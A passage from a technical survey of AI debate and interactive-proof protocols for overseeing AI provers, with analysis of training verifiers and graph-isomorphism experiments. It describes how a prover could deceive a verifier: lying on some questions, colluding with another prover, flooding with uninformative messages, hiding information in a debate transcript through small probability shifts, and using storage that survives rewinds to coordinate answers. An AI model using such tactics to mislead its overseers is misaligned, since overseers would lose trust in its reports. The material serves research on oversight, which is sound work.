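Suppose Alice's claim is false because exactly one of its ten subclaims is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice can't profit from a contradiction. If she picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains nothing, so Bob no longer loses just because neither debater can find the false subclaim.

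But Bob could give the same numbers when all ten subclaims are true, and his small doubts about each would then add up to a rejection of the whole claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the overall conclusion by at most ρ × ε. When the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, a 10% doubt about each can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 10.

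An argument from a majority can be much more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong. Each supporting study would then have a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

The main theorem has one half for true claims and one for false ones. In both, d is the number of levels and q is the number of subclaims at each level.

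- If Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable, telling the truth earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

If Alice lies on half the questions, she can expect about half the payoff. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the judge rejects the claim, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake.

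This guarantee requires a lot of computation from Bob. The bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can only use a few subclaims at a time. The bound also contains the factor 1/η². With ρ = 4 and three levels, the payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/256, and keeping the error below that requires 1/η² to be more than 65,000. Bob also needs Alice's abilities, because the proof builds his strategy by playing Alice against herself.

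The theorem also guarantees less than the older debate theorems. It covers the average over many questions, so Alice may lie successfully on a few of them. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds a response to it, so a Bob trained against one Alice may be unable to counter another. An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

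### An opponent who only has to sample

Li and colleagues replace Bob's probabilities in prover-estimator debate with random checks. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. Alice loses at once if the sensitivity is above a limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to the ones that matter more, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the last level, a human judges whether Alice's answer is right.

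Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and her claim depends on a majority supporting it. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the assumption, so Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of them by checking a paper at random. If she had said only 50 did, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob could reject her argument as too sensitive without reading any of the papers.

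The chance of following a lie down one level is at least 1/ρ, so over d levels it is at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. About 300 runs, each using one human judgment, then catch a false claim with 99% probability. By comparison, a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels has 970,299 endpoints. An honest Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim at each level she visits.

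This protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger because it covers every individual question. Honest play is also a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is best whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to match Alice's ability, because he never has to judge whether a subclaim is true. He solves a linear program (a standard optimisation problem) and draws a random number. The judge's own software could follow the same instructions, so it's hard to see why Bob should be a rival AI.

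Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Suppose an argument has d levels, its sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, and its final questions are all different. Then any checker that is right with probability at least 1 − e needs at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d human judgments, which is 52 for ρ = 4, three levels and 90% reliability. The bound counts the judgments Bob consults as well as the judge's, so doubly-efficient debate needs only one judgment from the judge because Bob has already done the searching. Improving on the bound would require some information about how the human answers are related.

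### Replacing the opponent with spot checks

Chen, Kalai and Xi keep a single prover and restrict the computation instead. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To get a false result accepted, a prover then has to falsify more than that fraction, and random checks will probably find one of the false answers. With ε = 5%, 40 checks miss every false answer at most 13% of the time, and 90 checks do so less than 1% of the time, however many times the computation consulted the oracle.

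The checks only work if the prover can't change its answers after seeing which ones the verifier wants. The cheapest protocol uses cryptography to prevent this:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the whole record.
3. It proves, again with a short cryptographic exchange, that the record behind the fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
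4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, the prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

The number of rounds is constant, and the verifier's time grows roughly with the length of the input plus 1/ε. The prover needs only polynomial time. But the guarantee covers only provers that can't break the cryptography. A single run may also accept a false result up to half the time, so the verifier has to repeat it.

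A second version works even against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier takes longer. Its running time grows with the product of ε, the number of oracle questions and the depth of the computation. With a million questions and ε = 5%, that is 50,000 times the depth. The verifier also needs more oracle answers when later questions depend on earlier ones, because one early lie can change which questions come next. The prover therefore commits to checksums of its answers at each stage before the verifier starts asking.

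Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer isn't worth much. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes, but not against a single bad clause in a long contract. Suppose three lawyers read each of the 1,000 clauses. A prover then has to falsify only two of the 3,000 answers to hide clause 612, and asking more lawyers never raises the share it must falsify above about one in 1,500. The product program has the same problem, because a single failing list makes it wrong. A claim such as "most experts would approve this contract" would be much easier to make robust.

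Their other route places no conditions on the computation but assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions to the oracle and another that encodes the answers. The verifier checks that they match at one random point, using a single oracle query. As with the encoded answer book behind MIP = NEXP, this check almost certainly exposes a lie. The protocol again relies on cryptography, and the verifier runs in time close to linear in the length of the input.

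A person can't answer a question that lies at a random point between two real questions, so this method doesn't yet help with human judgment. It works better for databases because anyone can extend a table to a low-degree polynomial. But the value at a random point usually depends on every entry in the table, so the verifier needs a trusted source to compute it. Chen, Kalai and Xi describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

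Both routes also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. This leaves open what to do when nobody knows how to perform the task, as is often the case when a verifier has to learn what to check.

### Rewinding a single prover

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with the verifier's control over the machine that runs the prover. The verifier can save the state of an AI model, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. The model answers the second question without memory of the first, so a single model can act as two provers that cannot communicate.

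In their protocol, the prover computes an encoded record of the whole computation, including the oracle's answers, but doesn't send it. Each time the verifier reads part of the record, it first restores the prover to the moment when the record was complete. Since the prover never learns what else the verifier asks, it gains nothing by adapting the record to the questions. The verifier then looks up a few random oracle answers and checks them, as in the robust protocols of Chen, Kalai and Xi.

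The computation must be ε-robust on the given input. After reading the computation once in advance, the verifier needs about as much time as it takes to read the input and output, plus a term that grows with 1/ε. It checks about 1.8/ε oracle answers, or 36 for ε = 5%. The prover's time grows in proportion to the original computation. A false result passes with probability at most 1/3 per run, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

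These guarantees depend on the prover having no storage that survives the rewind. A writable file, or a tool that keeps a record of earlier calls, would let it coordinate its answers. So the verifier can do without an honest model only if the machine running the model is secure, which may be hard to ensure when the model has to use the web.

Guan and colleagues also implemented the protocol and tested it on handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that takes six pixels of a digit as input. The computation ran it on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. With 67 million oracle calls, the verifier needed about 80 checks to keep its chance of error below one in a trillion, and it took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. The experiment shows that the protocol runs efficiently but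 not that it suits human oversight, because no people took part and a majority vote is an ideal case for a method that needs robustness.

### Fallible judges and selective provers

In all these protocols, human judgments define what is correct, and an algorithm does the checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies what happens when a person does the checking and sometimes makes mistakes. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, enough checks still keep the risk of accepting one below a chosen level. But every extra check gives the person another chance to reject a true claim. In the four-clause example with isolated provers, it took 35 rounds to catch a lie with 99% probability. If a person handles each round correctly 98% of the time and any mistake leads to rejection, a true claim passes all 35 only about 49% of the time.

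A correct verdict doesn't rule out manipulation either. In the product program, the lists [1, 2] and [1, 3] both expose the tie bug, so an honest debater can choose between them. That choice can convey one bit that has nothing to do with the bug. In a long debate, a truthful debater has many such choices about which facts to mention, how to order them and how to frame them.

Holland and colleagues analyse this freedom in the version of doubly-efficient debate where answers vary. Alice's probabilities only have to be roughly right, so she can shift them slightly without losing. The paper shows that she can use these shifts to reveal information about a hidden fact that the judge never asked about. The amount of information grows with the square of the shift, until the fact is fully revealed, and it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Bob can't object, because each probability is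 within the permitted error.

The theorem measures the information in the transcript, and Holland and colleagues don't test whether a judge's beliefs change. Still, a debater that can hide information in the transcript might also influence the judge on matters outside the debate. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob look for small deviations that persist over several rounds. This limits shading but requires more work from the verifier, and it doesn't guarantee that the transcript carries no hidden information.

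### The assumptions compared

The second and third columns show what each protocol needs in order to reject false claims. For a protocol to accept true claims, the prover making them always has to play well.

| Protocol | Honest opponent needed? | Equal ability needed? | Condition on the oracle or argument | Cost to the prover(s) | Cost to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical single-prover dialogue | No | No | Every step must have a formula, so no black-box oracle | Unlimited computing power | Polynomial time |
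| Original debate | Yes | Yes, both unlimited | None | Unlimited computing power | Polynomial time |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Yes | Roughly | None if answers are fixed; if they vary, small errors must have limited effects | Writing out and checking the whole computation | One disputed step, with many samples if answers vary |
| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, and Bob needs extra computing time | A stable argument | Alice must know the answers to her subclaims; Bob's work grows with 2^(3q) | One human judgment per debate |
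| Sensitivity-based debate (Li and colleagues) | Yes, but it only follows fixed instructions | No | Sensitivity of at most ρ at each step | Alice must answer every subclaim at the levels she visits | One human judgment per run, and roughly ρ^d runs |
| Robust single-prover protocol with cryptography (Chen, Kalai and Xi) | No | No, but the prover must be unable to break the cryptography | An ε-robust computation | Polynomial time | About 1/ε oracle answers per run; time close to input length plus 1/ε |
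| Robust single-prover protocol without cryptography (Chen, Kalai and Xi) | No | No | An ε-robust computation | Polynomial time | About 1/ε oracle answers for each stage of dependent questions; time also grows with the size of the computation |
| Single-prover protocol for polynomial oracles (Chen, Kalai and Xi) | No | No, but the prover must be unable to break the cryptography | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query anywhere | Polynomial time | One oracle answer; time close to input length |
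| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | No, but the prover must have no memory that survives a rewind | No | An ε-robust computation | Proportional to the original computation | About 1/ε oracle answers; time close to input and output length plus 1/ε, after reading the computation once |

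## Why is a reliable verifier hard to reach by training?

Each protocol in the comparison above gives the verifier instructions. When the verifier and prover both learn from rewards instead, training tends to stop where neither can easily improve. A verifier at such a point may not be complete or sound. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore look for a game whose stable outcomes, or equilibria, are exactly the valid proof systems.

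### The game behind single-prover dialogue

Let ℓ(σ, x) be the probability of a wrong verdict on program x when the prover and verifier follow the strategies σ. Write L_WC(σ | y = 1) for the highest value of ℓ on any correct program, and L_WC(σ | y = 0) for the highest value on any broken one. In single-prover dialogue, each agent tries to minimise its own loss:

- Prover's loss: L_WC(σ | y = 1) − L_WC(σ | y = 0)
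- Verifier's loss: L_WC(σ | y = 1) + L_WC(σ | y = 0)

Both losses include the first term, but the verifier's adds the second and the prover's subtracts it. If the verifier's highest rejection rate on any correct program is 10% and its highest acceptance rate on any broken program is 30%, its loss is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and the prover's is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove in Theorem 8 that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and the prover replies as well as it can. The definition of soundness also fixes the verifier first. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, however, the prover, Alice, commits first.

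The theorem requires only an approximate best reply from the prover, and the approximation can be very loose. Suppose the best possible proof system never rejects a correct program and accepts a broken one at most 20% of the time, so its total error is 0.2. The prover can then fall short of its best reply by up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The prover's best loss is −0.2, so any loss below 0.6 qualifies. This includes a prover that fails to convince the verifier of some correct program almost 80% of the time. The total error is still below 1, which is all that validity requires, but the exchange would have to be repeated many times before anyone would want to use the system.

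Theorem 11 gives the same result for isolated provers, which share one loss. Suppose the verifier accepts the broken product program if both provers claim that the customer dropped the rule about ties, but rejects it if only one does. If neither prover makes the claim, neither can gain by making it alone. A test that changed one prover's strategy at a time would therefore miss this flaw, but soundness also has to hold when both provers lie together.

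Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use a correlated equilibrium, in which the provers coordinate through a shared random signal. A standard correlated equilibrium still only rules out gains by one player acting alone. The proof also covers the case where both provers lie together, because it treats them as one player.

### Who commits first

Anil and colleagues had already shown, partly with a toy task called the binary erasure channel, that the order in which the prover and verifier commit to their strategies matters. The input is 0 or 1, and the verifier should accept only 1. It sees only the prover's message, not the input. The prover can send a certificate if the input is 1, a confession if it is 0, and a blank message in either case.

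Suppose the prover always sends a blank message, and the verifier ignores it and accepts half the time. If the prover alone starts sending certificates, the verifier doesn't read them, and if the verifier alone starts reading, it finds only blanks. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, yet the verifier is just guessing. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem.

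If the verifier commits first, it can adopt the rule of accepting only certificates. The prover then does best by sending a certificate whenever it can, and the verifier never errs.

If the prover commits first, the outcome is bad for a different reason. Anil and colleagues set the prover's loss to the average of −log(probability of acceptance). A prover that commits to revealing every input is certain to be rejected when the input is 0, which makes its loss infinite. If it commits to blanks, the verifier's best strategy is to accept half the time, and the prover's loss is only 1 (using logarithms to base 2). The prover therefore chooses blanks, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic. This result depends on the logarithm, because if the loss counted rejections instead, the prover would be rejected half the time either way and have no reason to prefer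 blanks.

The prover and verifier can choose their strategies in eight orders, which differ in who commits first and when the input becomes known. In four of them, the verifier knows the input before it chooses a strategy, so it can simply choose "always accept" or "always reject", whichever is right for that input, without learning to check anything. If both agents choose at the same time and see the input afterwards, complete and sound protocols are equilibria, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover. Every equilibrium is complete and sound only in the two orders where the verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the input.

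That result assumes that the verifier can choose a perfect checking rule. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proves a similar result for its game with a separate translator: in every verifier-first equilibrium, the protocol is complete and sound, and the translator is faithful to the original solution. The proof relies on a perfect classifier earning the highest possible reward, so it also assumes that the verifier could be one. Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of the game rules this out, because their verifier can't solve the problem alone.

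### A valid proof that isn't an equilibrium

The single-message result depends on perfect checking. Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 7 is a counterexample in which the verifier may randomize and sometimes accept a false claim. The inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the verifier should accept the odd ones. It can mix three rules: accept messages 1 and 2, accept messages 0 and 1, or accept everything. If it uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8, it accepts message 0 with probability 3/8, message 1 always, message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 3 never.

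The table compares two of the prover's strategies. One sends the remainder when x is divided by 2, and the other sends 2 − |x − 2|.

| Input x | Correct verdict | Message: remainder | Chance of acceptance | Message: 2 − \|x − 2\| | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reject | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | Accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Reject | 0 | 3/8 | 2 | 5/8 |
| 3 | Accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

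The prover's only other strategy is to send x itself, but no strategy gets an even number accepted more than 5/8 of the time. When the prover uses the remainder strategy, the verifier always accepts odd numbers. The error rates are therefore 0 and 5/8, which sum to less than 1, so this is a valid proof system.

The prover's loss is again the average of −log(probability of acceptance). Inputs 0, 1 and 2 each have probability a, and input 3 has the remaining probability. The remainder strategy adds a·log(8/3) to the loss on each of inputs 0 and 2, for a total of a·log(64/9). The strategy 2 − |x − 2| adds less, a·log(8/3) + a·log(8/5) = a·log(64/15). The prover would therefore switch, so the valid proof system isn't an equilibrium. The switch doesn't weaken soundness, because the bound of 5/8 already allowed for it. The equilibrium condition excludes this proof system only because its prover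 isn't misleading enough.

Hammond and Adam-Day also use this example to argue that an equilibrium can be invalid, but the strategies don't support that. In the equilibrium they name, the prover sends x itself. Unless the verifier accepts everything, the prover would do better on input 3 to send 1, which the verifier always accepts. The strategies instead give a verifier-first equilibrium that is an equal mix of "accept 1 and 2" and "accept 0 and 1". Its error rates are 0 and 1/2, so it is valid. The general claim may still be true, but it needs another example.

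### Average error and the worst case

The losses in Theorem 8 depend on the worst input, whereas machine learning usually minimises average error. Suppose a verifier always fails on 5 of 1,000 equally likely inputs and is always right on the rest. Its average loss is 0.5%, but its worst-case loss is 100%, so it isn't a valid proof system. Repeating the exchange won't help, because it fails on those five inputs every time. A verifier that errs 10% of the time on every input has 20 times the average loss, but it is valid, and a majority vote over seven independent runs cuts its error to about 0.3% on every input.

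Test data can easily miss the problem. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 inputs contains none of the five bad ones about 59% of the time.

Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which minimising average error on a dataset is enough:

- Worst-case uniform convergence: with enough data, the worst error in the dataset is close to the worst error on any input, for every strategy at once.
- Worst-case robustness: the strategy with the lowest average error on the dataset has a worst error there within about ρ of the lowest achievable.

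If both hold, with high probability the trained system's worst-case loss is at most ρ + ε above the best possible, where ε shrinks as the dataset grows.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the conditions can hold if, among other things, the error rate changes only gradually between similar inputs. Code doesn't behave like this. The two versions of the product program differ by one comparison sign, but a verifier that always accepts both has an error rate of 0% on one and 100% on the other. The proof also requires data from every small region of the input space, however rare. With 1,000 regions, the rarest with a probability of 1 in 10,000, its formula gives about 99,000 examples for 95% confidence.

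The allowance ρ is a bigger problem. In the case Hammond and Adam-Day work out, ρ is small only if inputs close to the worst are common. If training returned the verifier that fails on 5 of 1,000 inputs, ρ would be about 0.995, and the bound would allow almost any worst-case loss. They present the proposition only to indicate the kind of problem where average error might suffice.

They also suggest adding an adversary that searches for bad inputs. It picks one correct program and one broken program, aiming for the pair on which the verifier errs most. The sum and difference of the errors on this pair replace the worst-case terms in the agents' losses. Proposition 10 shows that this game has the same equilibria for the prover and verifier as the original one, provided the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last.

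The adversary must be able to produce any possible input and know the right verdict on it. For code, it would have to write new programs that fool the current verifier, and there would have to be a way to establish whether those programs work. Hammond and Adam-Day compare the adversary to the opponent in debate, but a debater argues about a program it has been given, whereas this adversary chooses the program. Proposition 10 therefore supports searching for hard cases, which a designer can do with a single prover.

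### Making the prover learn faster

Even with the right loss functions, ordinary training doesn't give the verifier the first move. If both agents update at the same speed, the verifier learns to handle the current prover, which may not have found the verifier's weaknesses yet.

One remedy is to let the prover learn much faster, in an inner loop, so that it has nearly found its best reply before the verifier changes. The verifier's update then accounts for both the direct effect of a change in its strategy on its loss and the indirect effect through the prover's reply. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2020 proof by Fiez and colleagues that this method converges, with high probability, to the neighbourhood of a verifier-first equilibrium. The guarantee covers only starting points near such an equilibrium, and the equilibrium need only be the best among nearby strategies, whereas Theorem 8 is about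 the best strategies overall.

Calculating the prover's reply exactly involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each of the prover's parameters, which is impractical for a large model. An approximation called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) replaces the inverse with the prover's step size, so the verifier in effect anticipates one learning step by the prover. LOLA may fail to converge, but blending it with a related method called LookAhead restores local convergence to stable points, though a stable point need not be a valid proof system.

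Anil and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent solves the binary erasure task when the speeds are reversed, with the verifier learning much faster than the prover. A certificate proves that the input is 1, while a blank might mean it is 0, so the verifier soon trusts certificates more than blanks. A prover that takes the verifier's current behaviour as given responds by sending more certificates. Blanks then become more likely to mean a 0, which gives the prover a reason to send even more certificates.

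They also proved that if the prover's updates anticipate the verifier's reaction, training fails at any learning rate. Each certificate the prover sends makes its blanks less convincing when the input is 0, so the prover learns to send only blanks. The two papers' results are compatible, because the prover doesn't anticipate the verifier's learning in either of the successful methods. The result for a faster verifier also depends on a task where certificates can't be forged, and there is no such guarantee for a persuasive paragraph about a program.

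Anil and colleagues considered Stackelberg training too computationally demanding for their simulations. They trained towards a Nash equilibrium instead and used their frozen-verifier tests to check whether the result was also a verifier-first equilibrium.

Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use these more advanced methods in their experiments either, which they list as a limitation. They trained each agent with its own copy of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to compare graphs, and used expert iteration for checking code. Their experiments therefore compare the protocols under ordinary training and don't test whether a method designed to find the equilibria of Theorem 8 would do better.

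### Learning to debate before a fixed judge

Debate is harder to train because the provers also have to learn from each other's arguments. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who repeatedly play a game with fixed rewards and too many possible moves to list. If each move is a 1,000-bit statement, there are N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves.

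Learning is measured by regret, the extra reward a player would have earned by using the best single statement throughout. Each player is assumed to have an oracle, standing in for a capable AI model, that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has said so far. An earlier lower bound shows that even with this oracle, an efficient player's regret can grow with √N, where N is the number of possible statements. For 1,000-bit statements, √N is about 2⁵⁰⁰. If the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before choosing, regret after T rounds falls to the order of √(T ln N). Over a million rounds with statements of the same length, that is roughly 0.03 per round, ignoring constant factors. The noise presumably helps because it makes the player harder to exploit.

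When both players have low regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither would gain by committing in advance to a single statement. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches the stricter correlated equilibrium. But both equilibria depend on how the judge assigns rewards. If the judge rewards fluent falsehoods more than true statements, the debaters will learn to produce falsehoods, even though the convergence theorem still holds.

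Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask instead whether the debaters learn the truth. Their judge is also fixed, but the debaters know only a set of possible judges, not which one they face. In each round, a Proposer states a label for a new input and defends it, and a Responder argues against it. Both then see the judge's verdict, but never the true label. A round counts as a mistake if the Proposer's label is false.

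Suppose the Responder is trained to minimise the number of rounds it loses in the worst case. If the Proposer always gives the right label with an irrefutable argument, the Responder loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy is equally good by this measure, including always conceding. Lechner and colleagues construct a game with one question, two labels and two possible arguments for each label, where this leads to mistakes in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. The Proposer starts with a false label and a weak argument a quarter of the time, and it has no reason to change because the Responder concedes. If the Responder's loss counts only the rounds it could have won, it always objects, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5 however long the game lasts.

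Even with that better objective, opposed debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones. In another example, worst-case optimal opponents can be wrong in half of all rounds, while a pair that shares the goal of finding the truth makes at most one mistake. The game has one special question, whose label is unknown, and infinitely many numbered questions, whose labels are all known to be 0. To defend that known label against an opponent, the Proposer has to guess a hidden bit that varies by question. On new questions it guesses wrong half the time and loses the debate despite giving the true label.

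This example is stronger evidence against the worst-case objective than against having debaters oppose each other. On a fresh numbered question, a false label would always lose to a good Responder, so the Proposer has good reason to tell the truth. But because the Proposer can't avoid losing half the rounds in the worst case, a strategy that needlessly loses half the rounds on the special question still counts as worst-case optimal. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. Their proof, though, assumes that the debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and an overseer who could count on that would need debate less.

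They also study judges who sometimes give the wrong verdict, in the easier case where the debaters cooperate. For every d, there is a set of candidate judges for which the debaters can keep their mistakes to at most d if all verdicts are right, but make on the order of k × d mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to about a thousand mistakes, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels except for k wrong ones, the number of mistakes can stay close to k. A verifier that is still learning gives many wrong verdicts. It also changes from one round to the next, and neither of these models of debate accounts for that change.

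## Why did only the single-prover protocol learn to compare graphs?

In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic. This small task let them control how much the verifier could work out alone. They trained agents under the single-message protocol, single-prover dialogue, debate and the isolated-provers protocol, and the verifier improved only in single-prover dialogue. Complexity theory does not predict this, since it ranks debate equal to single-prover dialogue and the isolated-provers protocol above both.

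### A short-sighted verifier

Hammond and Adam-Day generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 nodes each. Half the pairs are isomorphic. They used 80% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

Each agent reads the graphs with a graph neural network, which builds a description of every node layer by layer. After the first layer, the description can include how many neighbours the node has, and after the second, how many neighbours each of those has. Each further layer adds information from nodes one step further away. The prover has five layers and the verifier has two. Another component then compares the nodes of one graph with those of the other.

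These layers correspond to rounds of the Weisfeiler-Leman test, which Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2023) call a well-known heuristic for the graph isomorphism problem:

1. All nodes start with the same colour.
2. In each round, every node takes a new colour that depends on its old colour and the colours of its neighbours.
3. If the two graphs ever differ in how many nodes have a given colour, they are not isomorphic.

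A network with two layers can't tell two graphs apart if the test needs three rounds to do so. For example, graphs A and B could each be a path of nine nodes, numbered 1 to 9, with a tenth node attached to node 4 in A and to node 5, the middle, in B. They aren't isomorphic, but each has three nodes with one neighbour, six with two and one with three, so the first round finds no difference. The second round doesn't either. The third round finds one, because node 3 of graph A lies between the branching point and a node next to the end of the path, and no node in graph B is in that position.

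Among the 5,000 non-isomorphic pairs, the test needs one round to distinguish the graphs in 10%, two rounds for 20% and more than two for the remaining 70%. A two-layer verifier cannot tell apart the graphs in those 3,500 pairs. If it accepts whenever it cannot tell two graphs apart, it judges 6,500 of the 10,000 pairs correctly, or 65%.

The verifier could exceed 65% accuracy without a prover's help by learning which kinds of graph tend to appear in hard pairs. Hammond and Adam-Day built half of the isomorphic pairs by shuffling graphs from the non-isomorphic ones, which weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it. Graphs from hard pairs would still appear in about 3,500 non-isomorphic pairs but only about 1,750 of the shuffled isomorphic ones. Accuracy above 65% therefore doesn't by itself show that a prover helped.

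### Training and result

The agents can only send messages that name nodes. They learn by independent PPO, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Hammond and Adam-Day trained each protocol with ten random seeds, for 5,000 steps each.

The verifiers in the single-prover dialogue learned to classify what the paper calls "valid instances" almost perfectly. Performance didn't improve under the other three protocols.

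If "valid instances" means isomorphic pairs, the near-perfect result measures completeness but not soundness, because a verifier that accepts everything would also be perfect on those pairs. The comparison between protocols is more informative because it uses accuracy on the whole test set, where accepting everything would score about 50%.

### Asking for a matching node

Hammond and Adam-Day put the dialogue's success down to a simple procedure that suits this task:

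1. The verifier picks a random node in one graph.
2. The prover names its counterpart in the other graph.
3. The verifier checks whether the two nodes are similar.

If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can name a true counterpart for every node. If they aren't, and, say, 30% of the nodes in the first graph have no plausible counterpart in the second, each question has a 30% chance of exposing the mismatch. Five independent questions expose it with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

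However, a two-layer verifier could in principle reject such a pair without asking the prover anything, because if a node has no lookalike in the other graph, the two graphs differ in their colours and the verifier can detect that. In a hard pair, every node has a lookalike as far as the verifier can see, so the prover can answer any single question convincingly.

The verifier can still catch the prover by checking whether its answers are consistent. Suppose it asks for the counterparts of nodes 2 and 3 of graph A, which are neighbours. In graph B, node 2's lookalikes are nodes 2 and 8, and node 3's are nodes 4 and 6. Neither 4 nor 6 is a neighbour of 2 or 8, so the prover must name either a node that looks wrong or two nodes that should be neighbours but aren't. The same happens with nodes 6 and 7 of graph A. If the verifier picks one of graph A's nine lines at random and asks about both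 ends, it catches the prover with probability 2/9. Ten such checks catch it about 92% of the time.

This would explain how a dialogue can let the verifier exceed its own limit, since each check needs only a local view. The game also allows it, because agents can base their messages on earlier ones. But the description in Hammond and Adam-Day covers only finding a similar node, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which questions the trained verifiers asked.

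Alternatively, the prover may not have learned to pick good lookalikes when the graphs differ, and the verifier may have learned to recognise its clumsy answers. This explanation is less encouraging, because a better prover would then fool the verifier. Anil and colleagues' frozen-verifier test could help tell the two explanations apart.

### Why one message wasn't enough

In theory, one message is enough for this task because the prover could send the complete relabelling, but the messages in this experiment are too short for that. Two graphs of ten nodes have 3,628,800 possible relabellings, and a message that names one node in each graph can take only 100 values.

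The prover also chooses which nodes to name. For graphs A and B, it could name the two branching points, which look alike. The verifier can't ask about nodes 2 and 3 because it sends no messages before its verdict. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this rules out the node-query procedure. The result therefore doesn't show that one long message would fail.

### Why two provers might be harder to learn from

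Debate and the isolated-provers protocol let the verifier ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day say the procedure is harder to learn with several provers, but they don't measure why. Two causes seem plausible.

In debate, the provers may send conflicting signals, because the one arguing for rejection has a reason to name a wrong counterpart even if the graphs are isomorphic. The verifier then has to work out whether a mismatch means that the graphs differ or that the opposing prover is misleading it. Conflicting signals can't explain why the isolated provers didn't help, because both argue for acceptance and, when the graphs are isomorphic, do best by naming true counterparts.

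The other possible cause is the difficulty of training several agents at once, which affects both protocols. Even with one prover, the agents face a coordination problem like the one in Anil and colleagues' binary erasure task, because naming the right node helps only once the verifier uses the answers. A second prover adds another agent whose behaviour keeps changing while the others learn, and independent PPO does nothing to coordinate them.

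Adding a second prover that names random nodes and never learns could separate these causes. If the verifier still failed, the extra messages would be enough to cause the failure without opposition or a third learner. If it succeeded, one could train the second prover, first with the same goal as the first prover and then with the opposite goal.

Whatever the cause, good strategies exist under both protocols. In debate, the verifier could question one prover and ignore the other. It might do better by listening to both, because the opposing prover could point to nodes 2 and 3 of graph A and save the verifier from searching at random. But all three agents would have to learn what the pointing means.

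### Larger verifiers and more data

Hammond and Adam-Day also varied the number and width of the verifier's layers in the single-prover dialogue. For comparison, they ran the same protocol with a prover that sends random messages. Only the larger verifiers could solve the task. The trained prover made the biggest difference to verifiers that failed alone but succeeded with its help.

This gap is the best evidence in the experiment that the verifier learned to use the prover's answers. A verifier paired with a random prover can exploit the same shortcuts in the data, so shortcuts alone don't explain the gap.

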